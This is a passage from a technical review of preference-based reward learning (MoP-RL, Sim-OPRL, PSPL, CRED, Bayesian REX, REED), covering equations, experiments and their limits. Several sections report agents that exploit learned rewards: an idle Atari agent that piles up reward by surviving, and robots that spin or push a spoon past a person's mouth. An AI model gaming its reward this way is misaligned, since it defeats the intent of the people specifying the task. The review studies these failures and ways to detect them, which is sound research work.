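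The agent then plans with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure distinct from the cross-entropy loss. From the current state, the program draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. The dynamics model predicts where each sequence leads, and the reward model scores the predicted states, with a bonus for novelty. The program keeps the best-scoring sequences, called the elites, sets the distribution's mean and variance to theirs, and draws a new batch. After several rounds, the agent takes the first action of the average elite sequence and, like ReQueST's agent, plans again at the next step.

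At one randomly chosen moment in each episode, MoP-RL saves some elites from the last round of this search and some rejected candidates from each earlier round. Clips from the last round alone would look nearly the same, and people would struggle to choose between them. Candidates from the first round are close to random, while those from the last are the ones the current reward model ranks highest. If the reward model is wrong, the last round will contain bad behaviour, and the person can correct it at once. ReQueST gets the same benefit from its high-reward clips, but has to run a separate search to make them.

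From the saved trajectories, the program picks the pairs with the highest information gain, which the first section described in words:

I(r; y | D) = H(y | D) − E[ H(y | r, D) ]

Here y is the person's answer, D is the set of comparisons so far, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The expectation E averages over the reward functions r that remain plausible given D, which an ensemble of reward networks approximates.

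Suppose there are three networks. For one pair of clips, two networks predict that clip A has 5 more points of reward than clip B, and the third predicts 5 fewer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.92 bits, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.06 bits, so the gain is 0.86 bits. For another pair, the predicted differences are 1, 1 and −1. The average prediction has a slightly higher entropy, 0.98 bits, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.84 bits, so the gain is only 0.14 bits. A program that picked the pair with the most uncertain average prediction would choose the second pair and get much less information from the answer.

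### A head start from noisy imitations

If a person can supply a few demonstrations, MoP-RL uses them to pretrain the reward model. It adapts D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation). A network first learns to copy the demonstrator. The program then runs this imitator many times inside the dynamics model, replacing some of its actions with random ones. When two imagined runs start in the same state, the program records a preference for the one with fewer random actions, for example 20% rather than 60%. It also ranks the original demonstrations above all the imitations. The reward model trains on these automatic comparisons before the person answers any questions.

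The original D-REX ran the noisy imitations in the real environment, which is slow and can be dangerous. Adding noise has to make the demonstrations worse, though they don't have to be good to begin with. That is a safe assumption in a maze, where random steps rarely lead to the exit, but less safe if the demonstrator had a bad habit that random actions would interrupt. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of pretraining biases the learned reward, and they leave alternatives to future work.

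This pretraining is the closest thing MoP-RL has to a prior over rewards, because it sets the starting weights, but it isn't literally a prior. The information about what people want comes from the demonstrations, and the dynamics model is used only to simulate worse versions of them.

### What MoP-RL saved

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, the usual baseline without a world model, and gave both methods the same number of comparisons on each task. In the maze tasks, the agent must reach a goal and sees either its coordinates or an image of the maze. In the itch-scratching task, a simulated robot arm must touch an itch on a person's arm with the right force. Success rates come from 16 test runs and the itch-scratching rewards from four.

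| Task | Comparisons | Method | Rollouts before any questions | Training rollouts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% success |
| | | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| | | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 24 | 56% |
| | | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| | | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
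| | | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
| | | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% |
| Itch scratching | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | reward −46.1 |
| | | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | reward −26.9 |

If we count only training rollouts, MoP-RL solved the coordinate maze after 30 and PEBBLE after 200. After 18 rollouts, MoP-RL succeeded every time with two demonstrations but never without any.

Including the rollouts collected before any questions were asked, MoP-RL needed 1,030 rollouts for a single user in the coordinate maze, while PEBBLE needed 350. In itch scratching, MoP-RL needed 2,508 and PEBBLE needed 250, though MoP-RL also scored better there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a dynamics model can take a lot of data, but argue that one model can serve many users because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

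We can roughly estimate from their figures how many users that would take. PEBBLE's early exploration doesn't depend on preferences either, so it could also be shared. With five users in the coordinate maze, both methods would need 1,150 rollouts (1,000 + 5 × 30 for MoP-RL and 150 + 5 × 200 for PEBBLE). MoP-RL would therefore need fewer rollouts than PEBBLE with six or more users. Liu and colleagues didn't run an experiment with several users.

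The image maze is the only task where MoP-RL used less interaction in total and the only one where PEBBLE failed completely. But PEBBLE's designers had tested it only on tasks with low-dimensional states, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to images.

These results don't show that MoP-RL needs fewer answers, because both methods always got the same number. There was also no test of choosing pairs by information gain against choosing them at random, or of planner candidates against other imagined clips. All the answers came from a simulated labeller that made no mistakes and skipped pairs whose rewards were too close. MoP-RL also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, using 5,000 rollouts to learn the dynamics, but nobody compared this with other methods.

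The safety benefit is also smaller than ReQueST's. People judge imagined clips, but the agent still acts in the real environment during every episode of training. Before that, it collects thousands of rollouts, on most tasks by seeking out states it hasn't seen. A real robot exploring this way would eventually reach dangerous states.

### Questions when nobody may experiment

In intensive care, a program can't experiment with treatments on patients. But hospitals have records of past patients, and clinicians could say which of two courses of treatment looks better. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents Sim-OPRL, a method designed for such cases. It starts from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without rewards and never acts in the real environment.

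In OPRL, an earlier method, people compare pairs of trajectories from the records, chosen either at random or because an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them. Sim-OPRL trains a dynamics model on the records, and people compare pairs of trajectories that the model generates.

It trains five dynamics models and five reward models, each on its own random resample of the data. For each reward model, it computes the policy that would be best if that model were correct. It runs all these policies inside the learned dynamics and picks two trajectories, from different policies, for which the reward models' predictions of the person's preference differ most. The person compares the two trajectories, the method retrains the reward models, and the cycle repeats.

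When computing each of these policies, the program subtracts a penalty from the reward:

R_i(s, a) − λ_T · u_T(s, a)

R_i is one of the five reward models, and u_T is the largest disagreement between any two dynamics models about what happens after action a in state s, multiplied by the highest possible reward. The constant λ_T sets the strength of the penalty. This stage has no penalty for uncertainty about the reward.

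So Sim-OPRL is optimistic about uncertain rewards and pessimistic about uncertain transitions. It treats them differently because a person's answer gives information about which outcomes are good, but not about which would happen. If the reward models disagree about whether a patient should leave the ventilator early at some risk of relapse, a clinician can answer that question. If no patient in the records received a certain combination of drugs, the dynamics models can't reliably predict its effect, and a clinician's opinion of the imagined outcome won't make the prediction more accurate. Asking about such cases wastes queries, because the final policy should avoid them anyway.

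Sim-OPRL is optimistic only while it is choosing questions. Its final policy maximises the average predicted reward minus penalties for both kinds of uncertainty, because no further answers will be available to correct it. The penalties also protect against model exploitation, where a planner finds actions that look good only because the dynamics model is wrong about them. MoP-RL has no such penalties and even adds a bonus for novel states. This is less risky than it would be in Sim-OPRL, because MoP-RL observes the real state after every action and replans.

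### What the guarantee covers

Pace and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ H · R_max · C_T · √( c_T · log(H · M_T / δ) / N_o ) + 2κ · √( c_R · log(M_R / δ) / N_p )

The first term comes from errors in the dynamics model and shrinks as N_o, the number of recorded transitions, grows. H is the length of an episode and R_max is the highest possible total reward. C_T measures how poorly the recorded transitions cover what the best policy would do, and can be infinite if they leave out something essential. The second term comes from errors in the reward model and shrinks as N_p, the number of comparisons, grows. M_T and M_R measure how many meaningfully different dynamics and reward models the program has to choose between, and c_T and c_R are constants.

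Because of the square root, halving the reward error takes about four times as many comparisons. The factor κ is the inverse of the slope of the logistic curve where the curve is flattest. If total rewards never exceed 2, κ is about 9.5; if they can reach 5, it is about 150. When one option is far better than the other, almost everyone picks it, so the answers give little information about how much better it is. A bound with constants like these shows how errors shrink but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many questions are needed.

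For pairs drawn from the records, the reward term has an extra factor that is large when the recorded trajectories differ greatly from those of the best policy. Sim-OPRL removes this factor by comparing trajectories from policies that might be the best.

The bound also shows that a better dynamics model can reduce the number of human comparisons needed. If ε is the acceptable shortfall and ε_T is the part due to the dynamics model, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². For example, if the acceptable shortfall is 20 points and the dynamics model accounts for 10, only 10 are left for errors in the reward. A perfect dynamics model would leave all 20, so a quarter as many comparisons would be enough. Consistent with this, Pace and colleagues found in a small test problem that Sim-OPRL needed fewer comparisons when it had more recordings.

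The proof assumes that the program can represent the true reward, the true dynamics and the best policy, that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the program solves its optimisation problems exactly. It also relies on confidence sets whose correct width nobody can calculate in practice. The working version replaces these sets with the five-model ensembles and hand-set penalties, so the theorem motivates that version but doesn't apply to it.

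### Simulated questions against recorded ones

Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons each method needed to get within 20 points of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A simulated labeller gave all the answers. The last column shows PbOP, which improves its dynamics model by trying out its policies in the real environment.

| Task | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, most disagreement | Sim-OPRL | PbOP |
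| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star (five states) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 30% fewer comparisons than the better method of choosing recorded pairs on the three tasks in the middle of the table, and 65% fewer on the sepsis simulator. The MoP-RL experiments didn't measure this kind of saving in human answers.

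The star problem has the largest saving and shows most clearly why imagined pairs can help. Every recorded trajectory in it passes through a state with a negative reward. When a person compares two recordings, the penalty appears in both and cancels, so the answers reveal little about it. The dynamics model can join pieces of different recordings into a trajectory that avoids the bad state, and a comparison with that trajectory reveals the penalty. Pace and colleagues built the problem to illustrate this point, so its sevenfold saving isn't typical.

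The sepsis simulator is closest to the intended use. It has 1,440 patient states, three on-or-off treatments, and a reward only for survival or death. The dynamics models learned from 10,000 simulated patients, who received near-optimal treatment with some random choices. PbOP needed only 75 comparisons and Sim-OPRL needed 225, which indicates how many comparisons better knowledge of the dynamics could save. Pace and colleagues add that a hospital might prefer to show experts synthetic patients instead of real records. However, no clinicians took part, and a simulated labeller can score implausible patients as easily as plausible ones.

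The quality of the recordings also affected how many comparisons Sim-OPRL needed. On HalfCheetah, it needed 50 with recordings of random movement, 36 with recordings of a mediocre policy and 30 when expert behaviour was included. But recordings made only by a perfect policy worked poorly in the star problem, because they all showed the same sequence and left nothing to compare. Removing either the pessimism about transitions or the optimism about rewards also made Sim-OPRL perform worse on this problem.

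Pace and colleagues conclude that choosing questions to narrow down which policy might be best is more efficient than choosing them to learn the most about the reward. Their argument is good, because a reward function may be uncertain in many ways that don't affect the best policy, such as which of two fatal treatments is worse, and answers about those are wasted. But their main experiment changes two things at once, since the rival method chose its pairs by disagreement and also had to take them from the records. They didn't test choosing imagined trajectories by information gain, as MoP-RL does. The gap also isn't always large. With the number of comparisons fixed at 30 and the random HalfCheetah recordings, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and the rival 47, well within the margin of error.

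### Putting a prior on the dynamics too

MoP-RL and Sim-OPRL use ensembles to find where their models disagree, but neither starts from an explicit prior over rewards. A separate line of work applies Bayes' rule to both the reward and the dynamics. The method in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws two random samples from its posterior, each consisting of a reward function and a set of dynamics, and computes the best policy for each. It runs both policies, asks a person which trajectory was better, and updates the posterior. The two policies differ most when the posterior is wide, so the method explores less as it collects more answers.

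Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) extends this to cases where some comparisons already exist. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and puts a Gaussian prior on the weights and a Dirichlet prior on the dynamics. The Dirichlet prior amounts to keeping counts. If an action can lead to three states and each starts with a count of 1, then after eight observed moves to the first state and one to the second, the estimated probabilities are 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. The old comparisons update both priors, and the agent uses the resulting posterior as its prior when it starts asking new questions.

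PSPL also models how good the earlier judges were. One parameter describes how consistently a judge follows their own view of the reward, and another how close that view is to the truth. Answers from a careless or ill-informed judge then shift the prior less. In two small control problems, PSPL got closer to the best policy than the baselines did, and better judges improved the result. However, one baseline received none of the old comparisons because its design includes no way to use them.

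Agnihotri and colleagues bound the final policy's shortfall. The bound falls with the square root of the number of new episodes, and falls faster with more old comparisons. As printed, their bound on a judge's error rate gets smaller as the judge's knowledge gets worse, which suggests a sign error in the proof. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the quality of the judges affects the results.

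PSPL has a literal prior over rewards, which most systems lack, and it learns from comparisons. But it uses its learned dynamics only for planning. The agent carries out both policies in the real environment, so people never judge imagined behaviour, and the method lacks the safety that ReQueST was designed to provide. The information in its prior comes from earlier answers rather than a generative model.

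The largest experiment applied PSPL to image generation, where the trajectory was the 50 steps a diffusion model takes to turn noise into a picture. The rule linking one step to the next was already known, apart from the size of the noise. PSPL started with 50,000 recorded human comparisons, then ran 100,000 more episodes for each group of prompts, using automatic image scorers in place of people. Its pictures scored higher than those from the 2019 method, but collecting that many comparisons from people would be infeasible.

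### Changing the scene as well as the behaviour

All these methods collect preferences only about behaviour in the environment they were given. A delivery robot can't learn how its owner feels about gravel if the shortest route in its neighbourhood is always paved. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), short for "counterfactual reasoning and environment design", changes the environment until a comparison becomes informative. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and starts from a uniform prior over the weights.

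CRED generates a question by sampling sets of weights from its current posterior, keeping the ones that differ most, and planning the best trajectory for each. It then computes the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and picks the pair with the highest. An outer search repeats this procedure in different scenes, varying the surface of the streets or the position of objects on a table, and CRED shows the person the best pair from the best scene. This combines two ideas that Pace and colleagues compared as alternatives, and the combination works well. CRED builds its candidates much as Sim-OPRL does, from policies that would be best under some plausible reward, and then chooses between them as MoP-RL does.

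In simulation, CRED's learned reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 in a lunar-landing game, 0.98 in a tabletop task and 0.91 in street navigation. A baseline that always followed the current best guess at the reward levelled off at around 0.6. Using information gain to choose among random movements in random scenes did about as well as CRED in navigation, but people found the clips harder to interpret.

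Tung and colleagues told 25 people what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics, so that the learned rewards could be checked against a true one. Each person answered six questions per task. In navigation, the median correlation was 0.78 with CRED and 0.57 with random movements in random scenes. In the tabletop task, it was 0.97 against 0.75, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. People also found CRED's questions easier to answer.

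CRED depends far less on a learned model than MoP-RL or Sim-OPRL does. It uses existing simulators and planners to predict what would happen in each scene. Its only learned generative model is a small autoencoder for the tabletop task, which compresses the positions of seven kinds of object on a four-by-four grid into 20 numbers to make searching over layouts manageable. Where no simulator exists, a world model would have to predict the effects of scene changes that may never appear in its training recordings.

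## Bayesian REX: a posterior over rewards on pretrained features

PSPL and CRED put a prior on the weights of hand-chosen features. Such features are hard to specify when a program's only input is pixels, so Bayesian REX (Bayesian reward extrapolation) learns them from recordings and then applies Bayes' rule to their weights. It uses a stated prior and a Bradley–Terry likelihood, and draws thousands of samples from the posterior instead of producing one best guess. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested it on five Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

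Earlier Bayesian methods inferred rewards from demonstrations by predicting how an agent with each candidate reward would act. This required training an agent for every candidate, which takes more than 10 hours per agent on an Atari game. Comparisons avoid this training because the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the total reward of already recorded trajectories.

### Training the encoder

For each game, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of an agent at different stages of its training and masked the score. They ranked the recordings by their true scores, which gave 66 comparisons without a human judge. All 66 follow from a single ranking of 12 items, so they contain at most 29 bits of information.

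The encoder, written φ, turns four consecutive frames (28,224 pixel values) into 64 numbers. One of its training tasks is to predict which of two snippets comes from the higher-ranked recording. An earlier method called T-REX learns its reward from this task alone. The other four tasks are self-supervised, meaning that they need no labels:

- An inverse dynamics model predicts which action led from one state to the next, so φ has to record the agent's own movement.
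- A forward dynamics model predicts the next state's features from the current features and the action, and repeats this for five steps.
- A temporal distance model predicts how many steps separate two states in the same recording, so φ has to track progress through the game.
- A variational autoencoder, as in ReQueST, rebuilds the frames from φ.

Only the forward model and the autoencoder are generative, and the forward model predicts features rather than images. All the tasks use the same 12 recordings, so this encoder isn't trained on a large set of unlabelled video.

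### Testing 200,000 candidate rewards

Brown and colleagues then freeze the encoder, whereas methods such as REED go on training dynamics features alongside the reward. The reward of a state is wᵀφ(s), a weighted sum of the 64 features. The total for a trajectory τ is

R(τ) = Σ wᵀφ(s) = wᵀ Σ φ(s) = wᵀΦ_τ

The sum Φ_τ doesn't depend on w, so the program computes it once for each recording and stores 12 lists of 64 numbers. Scoring all the recordings under a new w then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If the whole network could change, every frame would have to pass through it again for every candidate. With recordings of 1,000 frames, 200,000 candidates would take 2.4 billion passes instead of 12,000.

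This makes Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling practical. The program starts from a random w, adds a little Gaussian noise, and compares the prior times the likelihood at the new weights with its value at the old ones. If the product is higher, the program moves to the new weights. If it is a third as high, the program moves with probability one third and otherwise keeps the old ones. Over many repetitions, it visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

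### How much of the prior lies in the encoder

The explicit prior on w is uniform over all weight vectors that have length one (their squares sum to one) and give the lowest-ranked recording a total reward of at least zero. The length constraint sets the scale of the reward. The constraint on total reward excludes half of the possible weight vectors, because reversing the sign of every weight turns a negative total into a positive one. It therefore contributes one bit of information, the most a single comparison could provide.

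The encoder contributes far more, because it rules out every reward that isn't a weighted sum of its features. It also makes some of the remaining rewards more common than others. Suppose ten features track the passing of time, one tracks hits on enemies, and all vary by similar amounts. Even though the prior treats all weights alike, a typical random weighting then responds about three times as strongly to time as to hits.

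The comparisons can't correct much of this. They depend on w only through the differences between the recordings' summed features. Twelve recordings have at most 11 independent differences, so the comparisons give no direct information about w in at least 53 of the 64 dimensions.

The encoder is not strictly a prior, however, because the ranking task trains it on the same 66 comparisons that later go into the likelihood. Under Bayes' rule each comparison should count only once, so using them twice probably makes the posterior too narrow.

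### Scores, with and without the self-supervised tasks

For each version of Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues trained one agent on the mean of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward. They averaged each agent's score over 30 games, and the table gives the better of the two averages. GAIL, which copies the demonstrator, received 10 recordings about as good as the best one here.

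| Game | Best recording | GAIL | T-REX | Bayesian REX | With ranking task only | With self-supervised tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 356 | 3,336 | 5,870 | 4,276 | 180 |
| Breakout | 32 | 0.3 | 221 | 393 | 410 | 367 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0.3 | 587 | 488 | 479 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 735 | 675 | 683 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 370 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 1,482 | 396 |

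Bayesian REX beat the best recording in all five games and T-REX in three of them. This shows that the features and the 66 comparisons were enough to learn a useful reward. It doesn't show that Bayesian REX needs fewer comparisons than T-REX, because both methods used the same ones.

The results are less encouraging for generative pretraining. Adding the self-supervised tasks to the ranking task helped a lot in Beam Rider, hurt in Space Invaders and made little difference elsewhere. Only the encoder trained without the ranking task is strictly a prior, and it failed badly in Beam Rider and Enduro. Brown and colleagues didn't test the forward model or the autoencoder separately, so we can't tell from these results whether either one helped.

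The self-supervised tasks were a response to an earlier version of the method, described in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. In that version, Brown and Niekum (2019) used an encoder trained on ranking alone and suspected that its features had overfitted the rankings. Their best Beam Rider score was 1,843. The 2020 version reached 4,276 with ranking alone, so more than half of the improvement between versions came from something other than the self-supervised tasks.

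### Exposing an agent that does nothing

The posterior also gives a probable lower bound on a policy's true return, which a single best guess at the reward can't provide. The program runs the policy for 100 games, averages the summed features, and multiplies the result by each sampled w to predict the policy's return under each plausible reward. If the posterior is right, the true return has a 95% chance of being above the 5th percentile of these predictions.

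Brown and colleagues applied this check to four agents partly trained on the true score, and to one that never acts. In Beam Rider, the idle agent survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. If a reward model gives even a small positive reward per step, the total becomes large, so idling is a simple form of reward hacking.

| Game | Agent | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
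| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | best partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| | idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | best partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| | idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| | trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest | best partly trained | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| | idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

In Beam Rider, the idle agent rates well on the mean but poorly on the 5th-percentile bound. In Breakout, the best player has the lowest bound. No recording had scored above 32, so the rankings gave no evidence on whether hitting the higher bricks was good. A low bound therefore indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may be good or bad. When Brown and colleagues added one game by the idle agent and one by the best player to the ranking, the agents' bounds changed to −13.5 and 289.1 respectively.

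In Seaquest, the check failed completely until they added a ranked clip of idling. An ensemble of five T-REX networks did rate the idle agent far below the others, but it also rated the weakest partly trained agent above the better ones.

The bound was also misleading for an agent trained on the learned reward itself. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, that agent scored 649 and an agent trained on the true score scored 2,135, yet the weaker agent had both the higher mean and the higher bound under the posterior. All the sampled rewards share one encoder, so the differences between them can't reflect anything the encoder leaves out. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on good features and leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

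### Priors from demonstrations and from smoothness

If the features are already known, a demonstration can supply the prior on their weights. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, did this with a method called DemPref. Before the demonstration, all weights inside a ball of radius one are equally probable. After a demonstration with summed features Φ, the distribution becomes

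p(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β wᵀΦ)

where β expresses how much to trust the demonstrator. Weights that give the demonstration a high total become more probable, and the method uses this distribution as its prior when it starts asking for comparisons.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons recovered the reward as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But on a robot-arm task where good demonstrations were hard to produce, three demonstrations worked better than none but worse than one, because they concentrated the prior further from the true reward. In a study with 15 people and a real robot arm, participants preferred DemPref to a method that used only demonstrations. The study didn't include a comparison-only method, so it doesn't show how much the prior helped real users.

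DemPref's prior contains information about what a particular person wants, which Bayesian REX's encoder can get only from the rankings. But DemPref also assumes the reward is a weighted sum of hand-written features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The prior has a mean of zero and assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Apart from a correction that fixes the reward at one reference point, the prior correlation between two rewards is exp(−θd²), where d is the distance between the trajectories' features. With θ = 1, the correlation is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2, so an answer about one trajectory has almost no effect on the estimated rewards of distant ones.

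Bıyık and colleagues tested this on a robot playing mini-golf, with shot speed and angle as the only features. A reward that is a weighted sum of the two always favours an extreme shot, so it can't represent a person who prefers a target in the middle. Ten people answered 15 questions for each method. The Gaussian process predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, compared with 62% for the weighted sum, though each person answered only five test questions. People also rated the Gaussian process's shots at 6.9 out of 9, compared with 3.4 for the weighted sum's.

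The Gaussian process requires a lot of computation when there are many features, and somebody still has to design those features. It also depends on the features as much as Bayesian REX does, because they determine which trajectories count as similar.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

The main objection to pretrained features is that they can predict the data well and still be the wrong basis for a reward. An autoencoder can reconstruct most of a frame correctly while leaving out a small bullet. Training φ to predict temporal distance encourages it to track time, which an idle agent can exploit. Brown and colleagues found that many of the Breakout features did track time, although the 2019 version, which had no temporal task, had already assigned too much reward to idling.

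Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means relying on something that merely correlates with what matters. The researchers trained reward models on 52,326 error-free simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks, then trained agents on the learned rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
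| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement was slightly more common in the better recordings. In the feeding task, almost every recording approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction. The robot moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head. In every task, the learned reward was higher for these failures than for the behaviour of an agent trained on the true reward, so the problem was the learned reward, not the agent's training.

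Removing features that didn't affect the true reward helped a great deal in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward also used. Collecting new comparisons as the agent learned didn't help either. Over 50 rounds, the agent kept performing poorly even though accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.

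Omitting a relevant feature did even more damage. When the reward model had all the relevant information for the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. An encoder can therefore omit information needed to learn the reward even if it keeps everything an agent needs to act well.

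These experiments used hand-written features, so they show what could go wrong with a pretrained encoder but not how often it does. They also give some evidence for learning better features. The reward model didn't learn to detect scratching from more data or with larger networks, but performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added one feature that indicated whether the robot had just scratched. Pretraining would be very valuable if it reliably produced features like that, but predicting frames doesn't specifically train an encoder to do so.

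Later work tries to give the reward model more information about which features matter. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects a reason with each comparison and trains the model to base its preference on that reason. This significantly reduced causal confusion. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate what determines the reward of a chatbot's reply from incidental properties such as length and style.

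### A posterior on a language model's last layer

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies a similar design to language. Its features come from Pythia-70M, a small generative language model trained to predict text before any comparisons were collected. The model's pretraining was therefore independent of the preference labels, unlike that of Bayesian REX.

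They also replaced the sampling with a Laplace approximation. The program finds the best-fitting weights and approximates the posterior around them with a Gaussian, which is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. Doing this for the whole network would take too much computation, so they did it only for the final layer, which has about 512 weights. They put no informative prior on these weights.

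Cercola and colleagues used the posterior to choose which pairs of replies to compare. Their program first picks the candidate reply that scores highest under a reward sampled from the posterior. It then pairs this reply with one that is likely to be strong, one that makes the outcome of the comparison hard to predict, or one that balances these two criteria. With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting predicted 59.7% of new preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% when pairs were chosen at random. With 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these came from a single run.

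All these reward models were weak, since random guessing would give 50%. Another reward model, rather than people, supplied the answers. Cercola and colleagues measured only prediction accuracy, which Tien and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting always favoured a strong second reply over an uncertain one, so the largest gain did not come from seeking uncertainty. The program also kept retraining about 6 million of the network's other weights, and the posterior did not include the uncertainty in any of them.

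*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) puts a prior on the probability that one reply is preferred to another, instead of using a distribution over weights. It trains a network to output a score for each reply and a confidence estimate for that score.

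## REED and Hindsight PRIOR: predicting the next state while learning the reward

Bayesian REX finishes training its encoder before it infers a reward, whereas REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) and Hindsight PRIOR train a predictive model while they learn the reward, using the agent's experience so far. Neither starts from a model pretrained on other data. REED predicts a short list of numbers that encodes the next state, but it can't generate observations because it has no decoder to turn those numbers back into an image or a set of joint positions. Researchers at Apple built both methods on top of PEBBLE, and simulated labellers answered all the questions. Both methods keep much of PEBBLE unchanged, so the results are a fairly direct test of whether learning to predict an environment makes a reward easier to learn.

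### A reward model that also predicts

PEBBLE's reward network has no information about an action's outcome. Metcalf and colleagues think people probably judge outcomes. Someone comparing two clips of a walking robot notices that it stumbled, not which motor command caused it. If several commands lead to the same stumble, a network that can predict the stumble can apply what it learns from one answer to all of them.

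REED therefore adds a prediction task to the reward network. The task comes from self-predictive representations (SPR), an earlier method for training agents with less experience. For a recorded transition from state s through action a to state s′, the program computes

z = f(e(s), h(a))

ẑ′ = g(z)

z′ = e(s′)

r = tanh(wᵀz + b)

Here e encodes the state, h encodes the action, and f combines the two into a joint code z. The layer g predicts the next state's code from z, and training brings this prediction, ẑ′, closer to the actual code, z′. The reward r is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, squashed to lie between −1 and 1. Since g is a single linear layer, z has to contain most of the information about what will happen next.

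PEBBLE's network mixes the state and the action at its input, so REED needed a redesigned network that encodes them separately. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that if the encoding of the next state depended on the next action, the reward would depend on the agent's current policy.

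Before each round of questions, the program trains the encoder and the predictor on every transition the agent has recorded. It then copies the encoder into the reward model, chooses the pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagrees most, and fits the models to all the answers so far. Only the labelled pairs train the final reward layer, but the encoder also learns from the much larger set of recorded transitions. By the last of ten rounds on the walking task, the agent has recorded roughly 200,000 transitions, while the 50 labelled pairs of 50-step segments contain at most 5,000. The labelled pairs also adjust the encoder, so learning to predict the next state restricts the reward less than a frozen encoder would. Prediction supplies the encoder's starting weights, which the program renews before every round.

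### Two losses, one of which can collapse

Metcalf and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the predictions. Both compare y, a compressed version of the next state's code, with its prediction ŷ. The distillation loss is

L = −cos(ŷ, y)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Training adjusts the prediction to match the target and ignores the effect of moving the target. Even so, the encoder can find a useless solution by giving every state the same code. Every prediction is then perfect and the loss reaches its minimum of −1, but the code contains no information. Researchers call this collapse.

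The contrastive loss makes collapse costly by requiring the program to pick out the true next state from a batch of candidates. In its usual form, it is

L = −log [ exp(cos(ŷ, y)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(ŷ, y_k)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates y_k. If every state has the same code, the program can only guess, and with 100 candidates the loss is log 100 = 4.6 instead of nearly 0. REED sets the constant τ to 0.005, which magnifies small differences. A candidate with a similarity of 0.99 counts 55 times as much as one with 0.97.

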